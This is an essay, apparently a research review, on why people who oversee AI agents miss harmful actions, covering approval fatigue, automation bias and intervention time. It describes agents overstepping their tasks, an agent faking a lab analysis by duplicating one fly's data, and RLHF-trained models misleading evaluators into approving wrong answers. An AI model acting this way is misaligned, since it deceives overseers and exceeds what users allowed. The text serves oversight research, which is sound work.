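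Overseers can also miss problems because they rely on a machine that is usually right, which is called *automation bias*. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simplified flying task in which they had to respond to changes on a set of gauges that stayed in view throughout. Some students also had an automatic aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. A lower threshold doesn't help someone who hasn't looked at the gauges.

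The effect can grow with use. Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments on AI assistance in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Over time, people relied more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When a direct-answer system later gave wrong guidance, its users were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola gives no figures for the size of these effects.

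Unlike the flying aid, AI agents fluently describe what they are about to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's actions would match its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions save time and are usually right. In the database case, the agent might describe its plan as "remove unused test data", and an overseer who checks the command against the plan will find that they match.

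### What an approval rate shows

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask the user for approval while the agent works. A single request to reorganise the login code can set off dozens of approval prompts, one for each file change, command and outside connection.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. An earlier count by the company gave 93 per cent. Because most requests are safe, such figures don't prove carelessness on their own, although they are often cited as proof of approval fatigue. In the database example, an overseer who never made a mistake would approve 99.95 per cent of commands and one who never read anything would approve 100 per cent, a difference too small to detect in a sample of a few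 hundred prompts.

Anthropic argues that habit explains part of the 97 per cent, since users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This comparison is weak evidence. People reject a plan because they would rather do the work another way, and few people have such preferences about a command that lists files.

The rules that users write for themselves are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules so broad that they allowed nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. When a user's own rule approves a command automatically, that user's miss rate is 100 per cent, however attentive they are.

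Users' approval habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. According to a news report on the study, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5 to about 9 per cent.

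Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but it means that experienced users have replaced blocking with live monitoring, which cannot stop a deletion that takes two seconds. A higher interruption rate also doesn't show whether users interrupted in time, or whether they were stopping harm or just correcting the agent's coding style.

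Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk in training AI systems on human feedback, as developers often do. If developers count a quick approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, making the overseer's job harder with each version. They describe this as a possible feedback loop and do not claim to have measured it.

### Tests with known harmful actions

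Measuring misses requires knowing which actions are harmful, so Anthropic showed a clearly dangerous command to 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The command appeared in one permission prompt partway through each session. Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

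Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. About 17 per cent refused it early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company has since made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had none of their own files at stake. The testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who click fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. The study does not report how often testers rejected safe commands, so it is unknown how well they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones. But the dangerous commands were obvious, so the most likely explanation is that most testers did not read them. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*,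 a blog post that shares its title with Anthropic's, readily believes that constant confirmation prompts fail. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims, especially about malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads.

Results from real sessions agree with the testers' results, but they are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety software had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. The difference may have other causes, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

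In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 overstepped them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who reviewed every action approved 96 of 238 oversteps, or 40 per cent. Another 44 reviewed only the 10 actions that an automatic check sent them, including all 7 oversteps, and approved 46 per cent of the oversteps.

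Many of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight went beyond the assigned task, but 88 per cent of the first group allowed it, probably because they thought it was a good idea. Only 21 per cent allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Yan's figures therefore measure how often people let an agent exceed its instructions, whether or not the action was harmful.

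The largest collection of decisions comes from a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, by the game's author, analyses about 409,000 of these choices. Players missed 12 per cent of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases a whole disk, but 35 per cent of those that read files outside the agent's task, such as stored passwords. They did worst on an innocent-looking command that ran a script containing hidden instructions to send data to an outside server. They approved it 65 per cent of the time, even though the script's text was visible in the history above the prompt.

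Players of the game also raised false alarms, blocking one harmless command, which set an internal source for software packages, 59 per cent of the time. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. The others who caught every threat did so at least partly by blocking nearly everything. The author acknowledges that this was a game, not an academic study, and that real threats are far rarer. Players missed more threats towards the end of each run, but running out of time may explain that as well as fatigue does.

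| Test | Share of prompts that were harmful or overstepped the task | Share of those that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| scalex.dev, browser game | about 34% | about 34% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% (7 of 18) | 40% |
| Yan, approval of actions passed on by software | 70% (7 of 10) | 46% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | one prompt per session | 86% |

Miss rates were highest where harm was rarest, as the visual search experiments would predict. Yan's second group is an exception, since most of its prompts were oversteps but it did no better than the first. The tests differ too much in their participants and in what counted as harmful for the table to establish the effect of prevalence. But all the miss rates are far above 1 in 100,000. Even at the 12 per cent miss rate for obviously destructive commands, the chance of catching ten in a row is less than 30 per cent.

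People do catch harmful actions, however. Sterz and colleagues point to earlier cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors. In July 2026, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems. Maintainers decide which proposed changes enter a shared piece of software. They are better placed than someone clicking through prompts, because a change can usually wait until they have read it, and the software stays as it was if they reject it. We can't infer from one rejection how many malicious changes maintainers accept.

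### Remedies and the failures they address

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen ways to support overseers but ran no experiment of their own. The case for each one therefore depends on whether it addresses a known reason that overseers miss harmful cases.

A *planted test case*, or canary, is a known error that an organisation inserts among the real actions to see whether the overseer catches it. A missed test is direct evidence of poor judgement, and the organisation can respond by giving the overseer a break, a different task or retraining. Planted cases might also offset the rarity of real harm by raising the share of harmful cases the overseer sees, but this takes many of them. If 5 of 10,000 monthly commands are harmful, adding 100 planted ones raises the share to about 1 per cent, the level at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30 per cent of the tools they were looking for. Reaching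 10 per cent would take about 1,100 planted commands a month.

Wolfe's group later found an easier remedy. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on every answer, helped volunteers keep a better threshold for reporting a target through long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. An organisation could begin each shift with such a burst, but nobody seems to have tried this yet with people who approve an agent's commands.

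An organisation can quickly identify a bad overseer by planting harmful cases, since someone who misses 86 per cent of them will stand out after a dozen. It cannot confirm a miss rate as low as 1 in 100,000 this way, because that would take 300,000 catches, or 250 years at 100 planted cases a month. The test also covers only the dangers that the organisation thought to plant.

In ordinary work, an overseer who blocks a safe command hears about it at once, but one who approves a harmful command may hear nothing for months, or never learn which approval caused the harm. This uneven feedback makes even overseers who started out careful more willing to approve commands. Reviewing a sample of past approvals can partly correct this, provided the overseers who gave those approvals learn the results.

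Requiring overseers to give a reason before they approve an action is meant to counter automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that at high-stakes moments the software should show overseers questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" In the database case, the assumption is that "test" means test data, and an overseer who writes this down may notice that nobody has checked it. A related measure is to have overseers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.

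The effect of requiring explanations depends on which decision needs one. Sterz and colleagues warned that overseers who must justify every override may stop overriding. Requiring a reason for each approval instead pushes them towards blocking, because approving becomes more work. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a lower threshold for blocking, with more false alarms, rather than from better judgement. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for 10,000 commands a month would take 83 hours, so an organisation would have to reserve them for riskier actions. Overseers can also paste in the same sentence every time, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people like systems that require explanations less.

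Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks address the decline of attention, but the Anthropic study suggests they have limited benefit for approval prompts. Testers early in their sessions still approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so a break that made everyone fresh again would only return them to that miss rate. Rest is more promising where overseers start out attentive, as in the clock test. Sterz and colleagues report that the benefits of training, and of displaying the system's confidence, appear inconsistent across studies.

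Organisations can also watch for signs that an overseer has stopped reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, whether the overseer disagrees with the agent less often as a session goes on, and whether the overseer still asks for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever an employer measures. Overseers could easily meet a quota of refusals, for instance, by refusing harmless commands.

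Having people set rules in advance failed as a remedy when Yan tested it. A third group, of 35 people, chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action by the assistant: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Deciding beforehand should avoid the fatigue of repeated prompts, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions at the moment of action. They then approved 67 per cent of the oversteps they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that was asked to approve each action.

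Overall, the rule-writers blocked about 20 percentage points fewer oversteps than that group, after statistical adjustment. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later than the other groups, so the comparison was not fully randomised, and the study does not establish why they approved so much. Their few "never" rules worked as intended, blocking 31 oversteps without anyone needing to pay attention. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, including the rule-writers, 33 of whom had approved at least one overstep.

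## Why is harm harder to recognise when cause and effect are complex?

Anyone who carefully read the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test could have seen what was wrong with them. With many other harmful actions, an overseer can read and understand the whole command and still approve it, because the danger depends on something the screen does not show.

### Four ways for a harmful action to look safe

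The effect may come late. If an agent deletes a file that the company needs once a year for its tax return, nobody will miss it for months. On the day the overseer approves the deletion, the only visible result is more free disk space, as it would be for a harmless deletion.

An action's effect may also depend on other systems. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe an example from a computational biology laboratory. The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from 0, while MATLAB numbers them from 1. If an agent moves data about a video between the two without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame. Both programs run without an error message, and the resulting graph looks plausible.

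Some actions do harm only in combination. Suppose an agent copies customers' addresses into a shared folder so that an engineer can draw a map. This is harmless while only staff can open the folder. Two days later, the agent makes the folder public so that a supplier can download a price list. An overseer who judges each step separately may well approve both, which would expose the addresses on the internet. Nobody can check for such combinations by hand, because 10,000 commands a month contain about 50 million pairs.

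Finally, the overseer may lack the expertise to judge what they see. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), an AI agent for biological research had to group paralogs, genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped them by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as one family. Genes can share those letters without sharing an ancestor, but a programmer might find the grouping sensible. Only a later audit exposed the error, which had undermined that round's conclusion.

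Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish a lack of information from a lack of expertise. In an early experiment they cite, people who watched videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes believed it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They lacked information, and a second camera would probably have helped. More information helps little when people lack expertise, as when someone can see every line of a mathematical proof but cannot judge whether it is correct.

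### A backup that fails weeks later

Suppose the company with the badly named database does have a backup. Each night a program copies one seventh of the customer records into a folder for temporary files. Every Sunday it combines the seven parts into a complete archive, and it deletes each archive after 30 days. The disk is nearly full again, so the agent proposes changing one line in a settings file to make the server delete temporary files after three days instead of fourteen.

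1. On day 0, the overseer reads the change. Deleting temporary files sooner is a common way to free space, and the overseer approves it.
2. On the next Sunday, the backup program finds only three of the seven parts. It combines them and reports success, because it checks only that it has written a file.
3. By day 30, the program has deleted the last complete archive.
4. On day 40, a disk fails. The engineers open the newest archive and find three sevenths of the customer records.

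To see the whole danger on day 0, the overseer would have had to know that:

- the backup program keeps its parts in the temporary folder;
- it needs parts that are up to seven days old;
- it reports success even when parts are missing;
- complete archives expire after 30 days, and nobody tries to restore one in the meantime.

None of this appears in the line that the agent wants to change, and three different employees may each know a piece of it. But the overseer doesn't need to know all four facts. Someone who knew only that the backup uses that folder would probably have asked a question, and an hour of checking would have revealed the other three.

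The harm is also not locally avoidable, because on day 40 the agent does nothing that anyone could block. Making a fresh backup at any time before the disk fails would prevent the loss, but the weekly success reports give nobody a reason to make one. About 13,000 other commands separate the loss from the approval that caused it.

### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Perrow attributes such surprises more to a system's design than to the people who run it. He compares systems on two dimensions. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and people cannot readily see. *Tight coupling* means that the system has little slack, so trouble in one part spreads quickly to others.

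The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) defines a system as complex when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of a given action, a definition that suits an overseer's job. It considers many healthcare organisations complex in this sense, but considers only hospitals to be tightly coupled as well. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, and he therefore called such accidents "normal", although they may be rare.

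In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, for example, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. A reading from another instrument led them to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Cutting it back would have been reasonable if the system really had held too much water.

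According to an Ohio University *Book Review* of Perrow's work, operators who have settled on a mistaken explanation find signs that contradict it "mysterious" and fail to treat them as clues that the explanation is wrong.

Complexity makes a harmful action hard to recognise, while tight coupling makes it hard to recover from. The backup case is complex but loosely coupled, because the company had 40 days to fix the problem. A command that deletes the database in two seconds is tightly coupled, but anyone who knows what the database contains can see the danger.

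Perrow also argued that extra warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident by making the system more complex. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The backup program's success message is a smaller example, since it discouraged people from checking the archives.

Perrow placed industries on his two dimensions largely by judgement, so his theory cannot predict how often a particular system will fail. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary with an example from aviation, also objects that a system's properties cannot produce an accident unless some event sets it off. This objection is fair, and it means overseers can prevent some accidents by blocking the events that would trigger them. But they can only block events, and the system's designers largely determine how far the effects of each event will spread.

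### Learning from late feedback

People can learn to control a complicated system if they quickly see what their actions do. The psychologist Brehmer tested the effect of delayed feedback by having volunteers play a fire chief who sends out units to fight a simulated forest fire. When the units' reports arrived late, the volunteers controlled the fire less well, and practice did little to remove the disadvantage.

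A delay can arise because an order takes time to arrive, because the units take time to affect the fire, or because news of the result takes time to come back. In each case the chief gives an order and sees no change, and needs more information to tell which kind of delay it is.

Another psychologist, Dörner, had volunteers keep a cold-storage room at a set temperature by turning a dial that took effect only after a delay. Many turned the dial further when nothing happened, overshot the target, and then turned it too far back. Some came to believe that particular numbers on the dial had special effects.

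In one of Dörner's other simulations, volunteers managed a fictional region in Africa whose people lived by herding cattle. The volunteers drilled wells, each of which looked like a good idea at the time. The herds grew and things improved for years, until too little grass and groundwater remained to support the animals.

These volunteers were steering a process they had never seen before, while an overseer only has to approve or block actions. Professionals who know their system well should do better. But an agent that can work on any of a company's systems will eventually reach one that its overseer does not know. The overseer may also get worse feedback than the volunteers, who at least saw the results before they left.

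### Answers that win approval

Mitchell and colleagues warned that training on human feedback could make the overseer's job harder. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training will reward both.

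Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. For each question, its 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers. The other model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. After RLHF, both models were barely better at their tasks, but the evaluators missed many more of their errors than before.

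| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted judgements of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the difference. Training had made the faulty programs harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests, and some faulty programs passed all three to five tests that a student wrote.

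Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast doubt on what caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it could still earn rewards for answers that sounded convincing.

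After Chandna and colleagues fixed both faults, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they put the faults back and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose during training. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model or on how the researchers prompted it. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators cannot check long texts either, but they had not mentioned this in the paper.

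Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. The human results are therefore still evidence that people approve more wrong answers once a model has learned to be persuasive, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary training makes models persuasive in this way. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and note that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people.

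Later work supports parts of the concern. In the *Machine Bullshit* (2025) experiments, RLHF made evaluators more satisfied and increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to mislead). *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more plausible and fluent. Neither result repeats what Wen and colleagues tried to show, because the first is about what models write and the second is about how well people judge it.

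### Checking an agent's work in a biology laboratory

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual. Passi and Singh instead observed a team that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory work.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to average the data for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly and duplicated its data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the numbers fell within the accepted range. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only because it reviewed the steps as well as the answer.

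Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. Before trusting an analysis, the researcher looks at a graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. This quickly reveals some serious errors, but not a one-frame shift, because the legs still alternate. Even an expert with a well-chosen check can therefore miss errors it was not designed to find.

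These few cases come from one team and include no miss rates. The team reviewed finished work, so nobody had to block anything. But the expertise these cases required does not seem unusual. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes ten scientists who used an agent on their own data. They sometimes needed other software, as well as their knowledge of the tissue, to judge its work.

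### Simulations and explanations

An organisation can try an action on a copy of the system first. This works well for detecting harmful effects that depend on other systems, provided the copy includes those systems.

In the backup case, however, an hour's test would show more free disk space and no errors. To find the problem, the engineers would have to include the backup program in the test, move the clock forward to the following Sunday, and try to restore the archive. They would think of doing this only if they already partly suspected the danger.

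Explanations from the agent are easier to obtain but less reliable. Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Even an honest explanation may not help. "This frees space by deleting temporary files sooner" is true, but the agent may have no more information about the backup than the overseer does.

Full records are more reliable but take longer to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivial question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh recommend showing the overseer a few cues that would reveal a serious failure in time to act on it. The graph of the fly's legs is a good example, although someone had to know that walking flies alternate their legs.

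### AI-written critiques

A second AI system can look for flaws in the agent's work and describe them to the overseer. Audit agents of this kind exposed the gene-grouping error in *DiscoveryAgent*. Recent tests on scientific papers give some idea of how much such critics catch:

- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93.
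- In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best single model found 71.6 per cent of the inserted errors, and all the models together found 83.3 per cent.

Combining critics helps because they don't all miss the same errors. But in Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were ones he had made by deleting information from a paper. Seven is a small number, but the pattern is worrying for cases like the backup, where the critic also has to notice that something is missing.

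Critics also raise false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critics found about as many real bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer false ones. Pooling critics can increase false alarms. If five critics each independently flag 2 per cent of safe commands by mistake, together they flag almost 10 per cent.

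AI critics and people also tend to notice different problems. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, people wrote 80 per cent of the comments about a paper's novelty or overall argument, while the AI systems focused more on technical details. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference, where authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. But 49.4 per cent agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0 per cent disagreed.

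These results are encouraging for overseers who lack technical expertise. But an inserted error is usually in the paper itself, whereas the proposed change contained none of the facts about the backup, so a critic would need access to the backup program's settings to have much chance of finding the danger. None of these tests measured whether overseers block harmful actions more often when they can read a critique.

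### Reviewing whole plans

Reviewing the agent's whole plan helps overseers notice harm that arises from a combination of steps. An overseer who sees "copy addresses to the shared folder" and "make the shared folder public" on the same page has a good chance of spotting the problem. A plan of 20 steps contains 190 pairs of steps, compared with 50 million pairs in a month of commands.

However, the two steps may belong to different tasks on different days, and then neither plan contains both. Agents also revise their plans as they work and don't always follow them. The agent in the fruit-fly task could have presented the correct plan, passed the review and still used one fly. An organisation that relies on plan review therefore needs a way to detect when the agent departs from the approved plan.

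A plan also has to be detailed enough to check. The biology team debated how much of the method to specify before the agent started. The agent made more assumptions when the instructions were sparse, but writing detailed instructions meant that the scientists did much of the work they wanted to delegate.

### When checking is easier than choosing

In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders says his Atari experiment illustrates that, in many situations, it is easier to check whether an action is safe than to specify the best one. To decide whether to block an action, an overseer only has to judge that action, not compare it with all the other options.

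Harm becomes harder to recognise as an action's effects spread. Finding one unacceptable consequence is enough to show that an action is harmful, but an overseer who wants to show that it is safe has to rule out all of them. In Pong, the overseer can do this at a glance because the researchers defined only one catastrophe. On a shared server, the overseer would have to consider every program that uses it. A specific critique makes the task easier, because the overseer can check a claim such as "this will break Sunday's backup" even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

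Checking is also hard when the overseer lacks expertise or when training has rewarded the agent for getting past similar checks. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run every program they judged, but they still approved almost half of the faulty ones written by the model after RLHF.

Sometimes choosing a safe action is easier than checking whether a proposed one is safe. The overseer in the backup case would need hours to establish that the server can safely delete temporary files after three days, but only a moment to suggest adding another disk and leaving the files alone.

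## How much time does an overseer need to intervene?

The overseer in the backup case could have spent hours checking, because a change to a settings file can wait. Other actions leave only seconds. An overseer can prevent a harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time from the first visible sign to irreversible harm

The time to act includes the time the intervention takes to work, such as the time a car takes to stop after the driver brakes. The time available depends on what the overseer can see, so slow harm does not always leave more time to intervene. In the backup case, 40 days passed, but nobody noticed any sign until after the disk had failed, which left no time to intervene.

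### A car, a control room and a software agent

Suppose a car is travelling at 44 miles per hour (about 70 km/h) and a pedestrian becomes visible 5.6 seconds ahead. With hard braking on a dry road, the car needs about 21 metres to stop, so the brakes must come on at least 1.1 seconds before the car would hit her. That leaves the driver about 4.5 seconds to notice her, realize the car isn't going to stop, decide to brake and move a foot to the pedal.

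Suppose a chemical tank will overflow 20 minutes after its alarm sounds, and closing the valve takes 5 minutes. The control room operator then has 15 minutes to work out what is wrong. An operator who needs 10 minutes succeeds with 5 to spare. But if the operator must first spend 10 minutes on another alarm, the tank overflows.

Suppose a software agent issues four commands a second while a person watches the log. If the person takes five seconds to read a command, judge it and press stop, the agent has issued another 20 by then. Practice might save a second or two, which is not enough, so the organisation has to lengthen the time before the harm becomes irreversible.

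### How long drivers take to regain control

The best measurements of human intervention times come from drivers who take over from automation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which reported 520 average takeover times. Takeover time ran from the alert, or from the event itself if there was no alert, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

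The drivers who averaged almost 20 seconds may have taken that long because their car gave them a 60-second countdown. In a study that compared a large time budget with a small one, drivers with the large budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Takeover times therefore reflect both how quickly drivers can act and how quickly they think they need to.

Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to drivers' takeover time. Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover in an experiment than at their first. An overseer who faces a real emergency once a year would get little of this improvement, because each emergency would be much like a first one.

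Alerts shorten takeover times, but it is uncertain by how much. Zhang and colleagues found that an alert saved 0.58 seconds on average, while *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a reduction of 64.7 per cent. In 486 of the 520 average takeover times, an alert told the driver when to take over, so these figures include little of the time needed to notice a problem unprompted. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that on real roads, many drivers of partly automated cars intervene without any request from the car, which leaves researchers no clear moment from which to measure response time.

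The averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most. Martens and Zhang (2020) stress in their lecture slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual drivers could take much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers. They add that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second and swerves into the next lane counts as fast. Almost all the studies used simulators.

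*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) recommends giving drivers the time they are predicted to need to take control, plus a buffer. In the studies it compares, researchers suggested total budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Taking control averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, though the studies judged success by different criteria. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, so a longer warning is not always better.

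Some cars on the road give drivers far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars signaled the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane. An average driver would have responded roughly two seconds too late.

### The 2018 Uber accident

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel to oversee the car. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

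| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down, towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and does not slow down for her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and suppresses emergency braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
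| about 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| about 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Moving at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The time of the alert comes from *Blind Spot*, published on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, and is consistent with the design the NTSB describes.

Once the operator looked up, she began to steer within about a second, faster than the average driver in the takeover studies, but nearly all the available time had already passed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for rarely checking its recordings of operators' behaviour. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had also cut the number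 of operators in each car from two to one.

The software also lost time because it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it never correctly predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have gained more time than any plausible improvement in the operator's reactions.

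Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over. In effect, Uber had put a hold on braking. Holding an action gives an overseer useful time only if the situation stays safe in the meantime, but the car was travelling at about 18 metres a second, and the system did not alert the operator when the hold began.

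Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. Even an attentive operator would therefore have had to judge whether the car was about to brake by itself, and waiting to see would have left less of the 4.5 seconds available to intervene.

### The ten-minute estimate for control rooms

*Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025), a paper for the European safety conference ESREL, says that it "can take 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in crises". If this is right, people in control rooms can need more than 200 times as long as the average driver in the takeover studies. The figure has three supports, none of which is a timed test of operators.

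Johnsen and Park derive the ten minutes from EEMUA 191, an industry guideline on alarms. They cite it as specifying that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, and they divide the hour by six. But that limit on workload doesn't establish how long each response takes. An operator who handles six alarms an hour might spend two minutes on each and the rest of the hour on other work, and a single serious crisis might take the whole hour.

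Johnsen and Park also cite US Airways Flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after hitting birds and losing power in both engines. The pilots took about two minutes to decide what to do, which Johnsen and Park treat as an exceptional minimum because the crew was very experienced and the cockpit well designed. Their remaining example is the radar that ships use to avoid collisions, which takes one to three minutes to identify a problem. The equipment accounts for most of that time, and the crew then needs more time to understand the warning.

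Johnsen and Park's conclusion gives a range of 2 to 10 minutes in one place and 3 to 10 in another. This is a reasonable rough allowance for planning a control room, but an organisation shouldn't assume that operators will reliably respond within it. The estimate is consistent with the driving studies, which measure the time to a driver's first action in a familiar kind of situation. Johnsen and Park also include the time needed to work out what has gone wrong, and they exempt driving from their estimate because it is more structured. Someone who has to judge an unfamiliar command from an AI agent is probably closer to the control-room operator than to the driver.

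### Too early or too late

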